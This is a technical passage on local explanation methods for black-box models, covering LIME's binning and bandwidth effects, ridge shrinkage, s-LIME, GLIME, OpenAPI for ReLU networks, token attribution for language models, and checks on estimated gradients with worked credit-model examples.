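The experiments also contradict the theorem's prediction that a very small τ requires more samples. On the bankruptcy data, the method converged faster with variances of 0.1 and 0.01 than with a variance of 1. The theorem assumes only that the outputs are bounded, so it has to cover noisy outputs, which can vary by the same amount however close the samples are. The networks in the experiments were smooth and their outputs nearly exact, so the differences between outputs shrank along with the offsets. With a noisy interface, a small τ would again require more samples.

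### What tabular LIME measures

Bringing back the bins changes what the coefficients mean. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the default software for tables. It divides each input at the quartiles of a training set, draws 5,000 samples by picking a bin at random for every input, and weights each sample by

exp(−k/(2h²))

where k is the number of inputs that fall in a different bin from the original and h is the bandwidth. They give the default as h = √(0.75n). A sample that differs in every bin then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches in every bin. The default weights therefore do little to make the explanation local.

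If all the weights are equal, each coefficient is the average output when the input is in its own bin, minus the average output when it is in another. For a linear model this is

coefficient = slope × (average input inside the bin − average input outside it)

and with the default weighting, the bandwidth has no effect on it. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the coefficients are proportional to the slopes and that inputs the model ignores get a coefficient of zero. But the factor in brackets differs between inputs and can be negative.

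Suppose a linear credit model's log-odds rise by 0.07 per thousand euros of income, and the samples in the four income bins average 17, 25, 31 and 45 thousand. For an applicant in the third bin, the other bins average 29, so the coefficient is 0.07 × 2 = 0.14. For an applicant in the second bin, the other bins average 31, so the coefficient is 0.07 × (−6) = −0.42, although the slope is the same for both applicants. The negative coefficient means that an income in the second bin gives a lower score than a typical income in the other bins. Someone who read it as a gradient would wrongly conclude that earning more lowers the score.

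The factor can also be zero. In one experiment, Garreau and von Luxburg used a linear model with 10 inputs and training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins but nearly all vanished with five, because the point being explained lay in the middle bins, whose average equals the average of the others.

The bandwidth can have the same effect under a different weighting. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) weight samples by their ordinary distance from the original. The formula for a linear model still applies, but with weighted averages, which shift as the bandwidth changes. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ and h = 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equal in size. At h = 0.53, only the second coefficient vanished, because the bin for x₂ was centred on the weighted average of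 the samples. A user with no other information would conclude that the model ignores x₂. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore advise against taking the sizes of the coefficients too seriously.

For non-linear models, changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a coefficient even with the default weighting. Binning also hides variation within a bin, since all points in the same bins get the same explanation apart from sampling error. Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a bin boundary may get very different explanations.

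### Why shrinking the neighbourhood can erase the explanation

If the fit uses a ridge penalty, reducing the sampling spread or the bandwidth to estimate the gradient at the point can drive every coefficient to zero.

Take a model with one input and slope b, and fit a line through the centre point with m samples of spread τ. Minimizing Σ(bsᵢ − gsᵢ)² + λg² gives

g = b·Σsᵢ² / (Σsᵢ² + λ) ≈ b·mτ² / (mτ² + λ)

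With 5,000 samples and λ = 1, the estimate keeps the following share of the true slope:

| Spread τ | mτ² | Share of the slope kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The model is exactly linear and the outputs have no noise, so neither curvature nor measurement error affects the estimate. Nearby samples change the output only slightly, so ignoring those changes adds little squared error, while the penalty on the coefficient stays the same.

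If the samples spread two inputs unequally, the penalty can also change their ranking. Two equal slopes sampled with spreads of 0.1 and 0.01 would be estimated at 98% and 33% of their true values. For each singular value s of the design matrix, the penalty multiplies the corresponding component of the estimate by s²/(s² + λ), so it shrinks the estimate most in the directions where the samples spread least. This can help when outputs are noisy, because it limits how much a tiny singular value amplifies the noise. But the effect of a fixed λ depends on the sampling radius. Dividing the offsets by τ before the fit and the coefficients by τ afterwards replaces mτ² with m, so the fit keeps 0.9998 of the slope at any spread.

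Small weights cause the same problem. With weights, Σπᵢsᵢ² replaces Σsᵢ² in the formula, and this total can be tiny even if the samples are far away. Tan and colleagues calculate the weights for an image with 20 regions, using LIME's default bandwidth for images, 0.25. The weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a sample with half its regions off and about 10⁻⁷ for one with a single region off. Only about 2 in 100,000 random samples have at most one region off, so a run with the default 1,000 samples will probably contain none, and the penalty will then outweigh all the data.

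These weights assume Euclidean distance, which Tan and colleagues set explicitly in their tests. With cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, the sample with half its regions off would have a weight of about 0.25 at the same bandwidth. Interpreting a bandwidth therefore requires knowing the distance measure.

Gaudel and colleagues found that, with binning switched off, reducing the bandwidth to 0.1 gave a coefficient of zero for every feature of one wine in a standard data set, while raising it from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise state that the coefficients of binned LIME tend to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. The weighting alone cannot be the reason, since their formula for a linear model does not contain the bandwidth. Without a penalty on the coefficients, multiplying all the weights by the same small number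 leaves the fit unchanged.

However, in tests by Tan and colleagues, removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable at small bandwidths. At these bandwidths, one or two samples have almost all the weight, so the equations are nearly singular. To make LIME stable there, the samples themselves have to be drawn closer to the centre.

### s-LIME and GLIME

Gaudel and colleagues propose s-LIME, which draws equally weighted samples from a continuous distribution whose width is the bandwidth. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise to the inputs. For images, it fades each region part of the way to black instead of switching it off. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient with respect to these features, if the fit keeps all of them. By the chain rule, a region's coefficient approaches the sum of its pixels' gradient entries, each multiplied by the pixel's value, which is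 zero for a black region.

They compared the methods by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the local surrogate reproduces, choosing the best bandwidth for each method:

| Data | Model | s-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | AlexNet | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| MNIST digits | VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG16 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| FordA time series | ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
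| Compas criminal records | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Compas criminal records | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Compas criminal records | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A high R² is easier to reach in a small neighbourhood, where most smooth models are nearly linear, so part of s-LIME's advantage comes from its narrower sampling. A test with logistic regression on the Compas data avoids this problem because the features the model uses are known. s-LIME found all of them, while LIME found 52%. The best width also depended heavily on the input. For the same ResNet, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 on three time series.

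s-LIME cannot explain text classifiers, because there is no continuous path between a word and its absence. It also has no advantage on decision trees and random forests. These models are flat almost everywhere, so a narrow neighbourhood correctly gives a gradient of zero, which is useless as an explanation. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation for them.

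GLIME, a general framework by Tan and colleagues, reduces to SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise and no penalty, and to the plain gradient as τ approaches zero. GLIME-Binomial keeps LIME's on/off features but samples them in proportion to LIME's weights, so every sample counts equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same answer as LIME. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the input, which makes it similar to C-LIME.

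The GLIME paper tested stability on 100 ImageNet photographs by repeating each explanation with 10 random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-ranked regions. The score is the number of regions that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 40 regions, two lists chosen at random would score about 0.33. Both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400 samples.

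The result for GLIME-Binomial at this bandwidth is less impressive than it looks. By the formula in the paper, the chance that a sample switches off a given region is 1/(1 + e^(1/h²)), where h is again the bandwidth:

| Bandwidth h | Chance that a region is off | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
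| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

At h = 0.25, 1,024 samples of an image with 40 regions would together switch off an average of 0.005 regions. Nearly every sample is the original photograph, so the regions' effects cannot be estimated separately. The near-perfect stability probably comes from getting the same uninformative answer ten times. At wider bandwidths, where the samples do vary, GLIME-Binomial is much less stable. GLIME-Gauss does not have this problem, and its scores hardly depend on the bandwidth.

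Tan and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of samples GLIME-Binomial needs to converge that is exponentially smaller than their bound for LIME. For 20 regions, the bounds in their appendix differ by a factor of about 10²⁴. Each bound gives a sufficient number of samples, so their ratio does not show how many LIME actually needs.

In a small study with 10 participants in each part, people rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. These ratings measure usefulness to readers rather than accuracy, because an explanation can match intuition without describing the model.

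### Whether a wide neighbourhood is a defect

The s-LIME and GLIME papers treat LIME's wide neighbourhood as a source of error. Gaudel and colleagues (s-LIME) argue that the gradient at a point has a definite meaning, while LIME's coefficients mix it with the effects of the bandwidth and the sampling scheme. Tan and colleagues (GLIME) add that weighting cannot make distant samples local. On this view, an explanation that reports a slope of 0.31 for max(0, x) at −0.5 is wrong, because the slope there is 0.

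The argument for a wide neighbourhood is that people seldom care about infinitesimal changes. Suppose a credit model lowers the score only once debt passes a threshold, and an applicant is 500 euros below it. The gradient with respect to debt is zero, which is correct but could mislead an applicant who is about to borrow 1,000 euros. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists this kind of problem, where a feature has a strong overall effect but a small local derivative, as one of the two reasons for SmoothGrad. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths for a more practical reason, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or change sign unpredictably.

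An explanation also doesn't need a precise local gradient to be useful. In experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a poor text classifier by removing misleading words. Both tasks require knowing roughly which features matter, and LIME can identify those using a wide neighbourhood.

A smoothed gradient with a stated spread τ has as definite a meaning as the gradient at a point. The user can choose τ to match the changes that matter, such as a typical yearly change in income, and report it with the result. Default tabular LIME is harder to defend because its coefficients compare bins instead of measuring the response to a change, and their signs need not match the direction of the effect. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, note that researchers commonly read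 LIME coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, which can be a mistake when features are binned. They reviewed 181 business studies that used LIME or SHAP, another popular explanation method, and found that about 42.5% went further and treated the explanations as evidence about the data behind the model.

The argument from typical changes also holds only if the samples are typical. Tabular LIME varies each input independently, even when inputs are strongly correlated in the data, so many of its samples may describe applicants who could not exist. With C-LIME, a user can set Σ to a scaled-down covariance matrix of real applicants' data. The result is still an average gradient, but over more likely combinations of income and debt.

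## Networks made of linear pieces, and models with jumps

The error bounds for smooth models assume that the gradient changes gradually. In many neural networks, the gradient is constant within each region of the input space and changes abruptly at the boundaries, and in decision trees the output itself jumps. Least squares can recover the gradient of such models exactly, which can make them easier to measure than smooth ones, but only if all the samples lie in the same region as the centre point.

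### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any input, some units in a network are on, with positive output, and the rest are off. As long as no unit switches, every layer computes a linear function plus a constant, and so does the whole network. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a linear region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that each region is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. The network is nonlinear only at the faces where regions meet.

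If the centre point and all the samples lie in one linear region, every Taylor remainder is zero. Then d = S∇f, and the fit returns ∇f for any offsets that span the input space. Their length doesn't matter, and nearly collinear offsets reduce accuracy only if the outputs contain noise or rounding errors.

This holds for logits but not for probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is linear, since it equals the difference between their logits. With more than two classes, the log-odds of one class against all the others, ln(p/(1 − p)), are not linear, because 1 − p involves a sum of the exponentials of several logits.

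### Why a smaller radius may not help near a kink

Suppose a credit model computes the log-odds of repayment from debt v, in thousands of euros, using a single ReLU:

z = 2 − 0.1v − 0.2·max(0, v − 5.1)

For an applicant who owes 5, the slope is −0.1. Another 100 euros of debt brings the applicant to a kink, beyond which the slope is −0.3. Finite differences give:

| Step Δ (thousand euros) | Forward difference | Central difference |
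|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.295 | −0.198 |
| 1 | −0.280 | −0.190 |
| 0.4 | −0.250 | −0.175 |
| 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.150 |
| 0.1 | −0.100 | −0.100 |

For a smooth function, dividing a small step by four would divide the forward-difference error by about four. Here, reducing the step from 4 to 1 only lowers the error from 0.195 to 0.18. The error reaches zero once the step is no longer than the distance to the kink. Central differences halve the error but do not make it shrink faster, because the kink affects only one side.

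The bound with L does not apply across a kink, where no finite L exists, but a weaker bound still holds for continuous models. If the gradient near the centre point never differs from ∇f by more than J, each remainder is at most J‖sᵢ‖, and

‖g − ∇f‖ ≤ √m·J / σ_min(Ŝ)

The radius has dropped out. In the example J is 0.2, and the forward error approaches that limit as the step grows.

Crossing a boundary adds less error when the gradient changes only slightly there. If 100 kinks of 0.002, one every 10 euros, replace the single kink of 0.2, a forward step of 1 has an error of 0.099 and a step of 0.1 has an error of 0.009. These errors are almost the same as for a smooth function with L = 0.2. A large network with many small kinks can therefore behave like a smooth model at ordinary radii, and the smooth theory is then a reasonable guide.

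### OpenAPI: testing whether the samples share a region

A user who can only query the model does not see the region boundaries. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, solve this problem with a method called OpenAPI, which uses one more sample than the fit needs. Within a region, the probabilities y of classes c and c′ satisfy

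D·x + B = ln(y_c / y_c′)

where D is the gradient of the log-ratio and B is a constant. With n inputs there are n + 1 unknowns. The method works as follows:

1. Draw n + 1 random points from a cube around the centre point that extends a distance r in each direction, starting with r = 1.
2. Query the model at these points and at the centre point, which gives n + 2 equations for each pair of classes.
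3. Check whether each system of equations has an exact solution.
4. If all of them do, average D over the other classes c′. The result shows which inputs favour class c over the rest.
5. If any system has no solution, halve r and draw new points.

The extra equation is essential because a system of only n + 1 equations almost always has a solution, even if the points lie in different regions. Cong and colleagues prove that when the points do lie in different regions, this solution is wrong for at least one pair of classes.

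The credit example has two unknowns and three equations. Suppose the samples lie at offsets of 0.3 and 0.5, both past the kink. There z changes by −0.07 and −0.13, so the line through the two samples has slope −0.3. At the centre point, this line misses the observed output by 0.02, so OpenAPI rejects the samples. Once r is below 0.1, both samples must lie on the applicant's side of the kink, and all three points lie on a line with slope −0.1.

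### Why an exact fit is proof, and when it is not

For smooth models, small residuals are weak evidence of accuracy. For piecewise linear models, an exact fit to n + 2 randomly placed points is much stronger evidence. Any n + 1 of these points determine D and B with probability 1, without using the remaining sample. If that sample's region has a different linear formula from the fitted one, the two formulas agree at most on a hyperplane, which has no volume, so a randomly drawn point has zero probability of landing there. A sample that fits must therefore come from a region with the fitted formula. The argument applies to every sample and does not require the model to be continuous.

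The proof assumes that the centre point, like the samples, comes from a continuous distribution, although the user does not draw the centre point at random. Real data and thresholds are often round numbers, so an applicant can lie exactly on a kink. In an example with one input, both samples then fall on the same side of the kink half the time. When they do, OpenAPI accepts the slope on that side, even though the gradient at the applicant's own position does not exist.

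Rounded outputs break the guarantee more seriously. With the earlier credit interface, every query returns 0.40 once r has shrunk to about 30 euros, so all the equations agree exactly and a gradient of zero passes the test.

A model with smooth activation functions is curved everywhere, so in exact arithmetic the extra equation almost never holds. Software has to allow a small tolerance because computers round. Passing the test then shows only that the model is nearly linear across the sample, and the error depends on curvature again. This limits OpenAPI's guarantee for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention layers contain softmax functions, which are smooth.

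### Tests on handwritten digits and clothing

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same 28 × 28 format. On each data set they trained a ReLU network with layers of 784, 256, 128, 100 and 10 units, and a logistic model tree, which sorts inputs into leaves and applies a separate logistic regression in each. They knew the exact answer for both models and compared the methods on 1,000 test images per data set. The last column below is calculated from the 785 new queries that each round requires.

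| Model | Data | Test accuracy | Average rounds | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model tree | Fashion-MNIST | 87.0% | 6.0 | 4,700 |
| Logistic model tree | MNIST | 94.9% | 8.6 | 6,800 |
| ReLU network | Fashion-MNIST | 86.5% | 10.3 | 8,100 |
| ReLU network | MNIST | 97.1% | 10.8 | 8,500 |

OpenAPI's final samples were always in the same region as the centre point, and its gradients were the most accurate. The other methods used fixed distances of 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. At larger distances, their samples crossed region boundaries. At extremely small distances, confident predictions hardly changed and rounding errors dominated. The shrinkage described in the previous section made LIME with a ridge penalty return an almost constant function at small distances, while LIME without the penalty did much better.

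However, a fixed step of 10⁻⁴ with central differences kept every sample in the right region for all the tree predictions and at least 99% of the network predictions. Forward differences at that step would need 785 queries, about a tenth of what OpenAPI used on the networks. With the extra queries, OpenAPI can flag the remaining images and find a suitable radius for a model nobody has measured.

### How large the linear regions are

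Anyone with access to a network's internals can easily calculate the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. If a unit's weighted sum is z, the boundary where it switches lies at a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖, and the smallest such value over all units is the distance to the edge of the region. Lee and colleagues calculated this distance for a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. The median was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 test images was 0.0091. No two of these images lay in the same region. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single gray level moves the image by 0.0039, more than six times the median distance.

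OpenAPI could use longer offsets than this. On the MNIST network it typically stopped at an r of about 0.001, at which a typical sample is 0.018 from the centre point. The two networks differ, but geometry explains much of why the offsets could be longer. With 784 inputs, a random offset typically has only 1/28 of its length perpendicular to a given boundary, so it can be much longer than the shortest distance to that boundary without crossing it.

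There are also many regions. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted about 5 million in networks with five inputs and just 64 hidden units. They prove that a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, however large the network is. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions on a flat slice through three images. A Fashion-MNIST classifier had 78,178 regions. The same encoder trained without labels, using SimCLR, had 8,080, and their average area was nine times as large. The training method alone can therefore change the appropriate radius.

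Evidence on how regions change during training is mixed. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the nearest boundary stays roughly constant. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites later work by Humayun and colleagues, in which regions move away from the data and towards the decision boundary late in training. If that is common, explanations for applicants close to a credit threshold, who have the most reason to ask for one, would need the smallest sampling radius.

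A gradient may stay accurate beyond its own linear region, since neighbouring regions may have similar gradients. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far gradients stay accurate for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features. They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs along random directions and recorded the distance at which the encoder's response departed from the gradient's prediction by more than 10%, in squared length or in direction. Distances are root-mean-square changes per pixel, in gray levels out of 255. The median was 0.05 for CLIP, between 0.12 and 0.16 for three supervised networks, and 0.31 for DINOv2. In the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, the distance was much shorter, and for four encoders the median was at or below 0.0066, the smallest change measured.

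Smoother changes helped little. When Szymkowiak and colleagues restricted the perturbations to particular ranges of spatial frequency, including very gradual variations, the medians still lay between 0.07 and 0.40. Grouping pixels into regions therefore saves queries without allowing much larger changes. SmoothGrad's recommended noise of at least 10% of the pixel range is about 25 gray levels, roughly 80 to 500 times the departure distances. It therefore averages over a far wider neighbourhood than the one where the local gradient holds.

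Many interfaces accept only whole gray levels, which rules out small changes to every pixel at once. A user can instead raise a few pixel values by one level each. Raising 1% of them gives a root-mean-square change of 0.1 gray levels. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test such sparse changes, so the user would have to check whether the response is still linear.

Past the departure point, a gradient can still predict whether the output will rise or fall. ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images, shifts each image by 0.357 gray levels to raise the classifier's confidence score. In four classifiers, the score rose as predicted for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was 31% to 64% of the predicted size. The shifts followed the gradient, so this result may not hold for arbitrary directions.

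### Decision trees and categorical inputs

Decision trees, random forests (which average many trees) and boosted ensembles (which add them up) have outputs that are constant between jumps. The gradient does not exist at the jumps and is zero elsewhere. OpenAPI, like s-LIME with a narrow neighbourhood, would correctly return zero between jumps, but that value does not indicate how close or how large the next jump is.

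A wider sample detects the jump, but the slope it gives depends on the spread. Suppose a tree lowers an applicant's log-odds by 0.5 when debt passes 5.5 thousand euros, and the applicant owes 5. A linear fit to Gaussian samples, as in C-LIME, has an expected slope of −0.5·φ(0.5/τ)/τ, where φ is the standard normal density:

| Spread τ (thousand euros) | Fitted slope per thousand |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.000007 |
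| 0.5 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −0.18 |
| 5 | −0.04 |

The applicant would learn more from the threshold and the size of the drop. If there is only one jump between 5 and 6, ten queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, locate it to within a euro.

For a large forest, a fitted slope can be a fair summary. A hundred drops of 0.005 spread over a thousand euros approximate a slope of −0.5 per thousand euros when the change considered is several hundred euros. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so the explanation of a forest is the average of its trees' explanations. The same is true of S⁺d, which is linear in the outputs. This helps researchers analyse the method, but a user who can query only the whole forest cannot see the individual trees.

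Categorical inputs, such as type of employment, cannot change by small amounts. Software often encodes them as zeros and ones, and some interfaces would accept a value of 0.5, but that value describes no real applicant. The meaningful quantity is the difference in output when one category replaces another. For numerical inputs, the user can still fit a gradient with the categories fixed, and repeat the fit for another category to see whether the sensitivities change.

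### Deleting words from a prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model converts each token to a vector, and its output has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a user who can submit only text cannot make small changes to the vector. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, note that the smallest possible change is to replace a token with its nearest neighbour.

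Deleting words is the more common approach. LIME for text, which Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. By default, it queries the model on 5,000 such texts and fits its usual on/off coefficients, one for each distinct word. On average, just over half of the distinct words are missing, so each coefficient describes a word's effect across versions of the text with many words missing.

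An invented sentiment model shows how this can differ from the word's effect in the original:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| not good | −1 |
| good | 1 |
| not | 0 |
| neither | 0 |

If all four versions count equally, the coefficient of "good" is the average score with the word minus the average without it, which is 0 − 0 = 0. But deleting "good" from the full phrase raises the score from −1 to 0. The word lowers the score after "not" and raises it without "not", and the regression averages the two effects. Neither the coefficient nor the change from deleting the word is a derivative, because the word is either present or absent.

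As with tables, changing the bandwidth can reverse a coefficient's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2; the default is 0.25. They prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number they prove sufficient increases with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. For 30 words that factor alone is about 2 × 10¹³, so the theorem does not show that 5,000 samples are enough. The results are sensible for simple models, such as one that is linear in its word features, where a word's coefficient is approximately the model's weight for it times the word's value in the document.

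Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SMA*, use a similar regression as part of a method for tracing where a large language model's answer came from. They alter words in the prompt many times and fit a ridge regression to estimate each token's influence. They describe this as zero-order optimisation, a term for methods that estimate gradients from outputs. Because the alterations replace or mask whole words, the coefficients are again average effects of finite changes.

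A user with access to token probabilities can measure the effect of a single change more directly. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability given only the other prompt tokens, then taking the logarithm. If these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The score applies to the actual prompt instead of an average over altered prompts, but it does not show how tokens act together.

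### When the interface returns only text

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the model recommends a loan, the user can sample answers to two versions of a prompt and compare the share of answers that have the property. With 100 answers to each version and shares near one half, a difference smaller than about 0.14 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

For open-ended answers, Rauba and colleagues replace a token with each of several near neighbours, sample repeated responses to each version of the prompt and convert the responses to vectors that represent their meaning. They then test whether responses to the altered prompt differ from the original responses by more than the original responses differ among themselves. With 50 tokens, five neighbours for each and 20 responses per version, this would take about 5,000 responses. The method measures how strongly the answers shift but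 not in which direction. The result also depends on the chosen replacements, since a token can look unimportant because its neighbours mean almost the same thing.

Another option is to train a surrogate on responses collected in advance. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train one network to score how well prompt and response sentences belong together, and a second to pick out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen part of the answer. After training, explaining a response takes no further queries. But Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence can match the answer closely even if the model would have written the same answer without it, so to learn the effect of removing that sentence, a user still has to remove it and query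 the model again.

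## Checking an estimate and deciding what it supports

A user who can choose queries can test an estimated gradient without seeing inside the model. Five checks use only the outputs and the offsets:

| Check | Further queries | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_min of the scaled design matrix | None | Directions that the offsets hardly cover | Curvature, noise and kinks |
| Residuals of the fit | None, but it needs m > n | Curvature or noise that makes the equations conflict | Errors in unsampled directions, and curvature that the slopes absorb |
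| Prediction of held-out nearby outputs | A few | Wrong slopes along the held-out offsets | Wrong slopes in other directions |
| Repetition with fresh samples | At least m per repeat | Random noise and chance variation in the offsets | Errors that all the repeats share |
| Comparison of radii Δ, Δ/2 and Δ/4 | About 2m | Truncation error, noise, and nearby kinks or jumps | Unsampled directions, and details much smaller than Δ/4 |

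Rounded outputs can pass all five, as they can OpenAPI's test, so the user also has to check whether the outputs vary at all.

### A good fit with a wrong gradient

Take the credit model z = −1 + 0.05u − 0.3v + 0.004uv again, for the applicant who earns 30 and owes 5. Suppose that a user reuses old queries in which income and debt always changed by the same amount:

| Offset | Change in z | Change the fit predicts |
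|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.106 | −0.110 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.054 | −0.055 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.114 | 0.110 |

No residual exceeds 0.004, but the fit gives a gradient of (−0.055, −0.055) instead of (0.07, −0.18). The single query at (1, 1) gave the same wrong gradient earlier. Drawing new samples along the same line or using smaller radii doesn't change the result. The fit also predicts the model's output at a held-out query, (0.7, 0.7), to within 0.002.

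The smallest singular value is zero, which reveals the problem. The singular value decomposition also gives the direction that the samples missed, (1, −1). One query in that direction is enough to show the error, because z rises by 0.246 while the fit predicts no change. Held-out offsets should therefore include the directions with the smallest singular values.

Held-out errors also need a yardstick, since near the centre point even a useless gradient makes small errors. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compares a surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

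skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the surrogate) / (mean squared error of the reference)

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that only matches the reference scores 0. For a gradient, a natural reference is to predict no change. If income alone rises by one thousand euros, z rises by 0.07, but the fit above predicts a fall of 0.055. Its skill is therefore 1 − 0.125²/0.07² = −2.2.

### Comparing three radii

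For this check, the user shrinks all the sample's offsets by the same factor. If the model is smooth, the truncation error of a linear fit is roughly CΔ for some fixed vector C. The estimates at Δ, Δ/2 and Δ/4 then differ by roughly CΔ/2 and CΔ/4, so the second difference is about half the first. For central differences, the error is roughly CΔ² and the differences are roughly 3CΔ²/4 and 3CΔ²/16, so the second is about a quarter of the first.

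| Model and formula | Δ | Estimate at Δ | At Δ/2 | At Δ/4 | First difference divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ at 1, forward | 0.1 | 3.3100 | 3.1525 | 3.0756 | 2.05 |
| x³ at 1, central | 0.1 | 3.0100 | 3.0025 | 3.0006 | 4 |
| Credit model with a kink, forward | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.5 |

When the ratio is as expected, you can also use the differences to estimate the remaining error. For a linear fit, the error at Δ/4 is about as large as the last difference. In this example, the difference is 0.077 and the error is 0.076. For central differences, the error is about a third of the last difference.

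A ratio near 0.5 means the estimates are moving apart as the radius shrinks. In the last row of the table, a kink just inside the sampled range causes this. Random noise has the same effect on average, because its contribution doubles each time the radius halves. Repeating a query helps distinguish noise from a kink, and if noise is the cause, a larger radius reduces its effect.

When a kink lies exactly on the centre point, the estimates agree at every radius even though no gradient exists. For max(0, x) at zero, for example, the forward difference is always 1 and the central difference is always 0.5. If the offsets are random, the user should reuse the same directions at all three radii, because otherwise chance variation between samples will hide the pattern.

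### Repeatable explanations can be inaccurate

Repetition is the easiest check to misread, because even near-perfect agreement between runs is no evidence that the estimated slopes are right. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network trained on Californian house values. LIME with its usual linear surrogate scored 0.999 for stability, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, but its R² was only 0.297. A low R² over a wide neighbourhood doesn't, however, prove that the slopes at the centre are wrong.

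### Fidelity, validity and sensitivity in Burger's experiments

Burger's study, from November 2026, separates three diagnostics that a single reliability score would blur:

- fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the model;
- perturbation validity, which is whether the sampled inputs could exist;
- sensitivity, which is how much the coefficients change when the sampling does.

The fidelity experiment used artificial data with two inputs, in which the two classes form interlocking half-moons. Burger trained a neural network on the data and chose 50 points where its prediction was almost evenly split between the classes. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 Gaussian samples with a spread of 1, then tested it on 4,500 fresh samples.

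| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Mean squared error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by the share of samples in each region. The innermost region contributes only 0.043 × 0.109, or about 0.005, so a much worse fit there would barely change the overall error. Relative to a constant prediction, skill was 0.74 overall but 0.26 near the explained points. All 50 points lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Adding inputs reduces the innermost region's weight further. With ten inputs and the same spread, only about 1.5 samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the centre.

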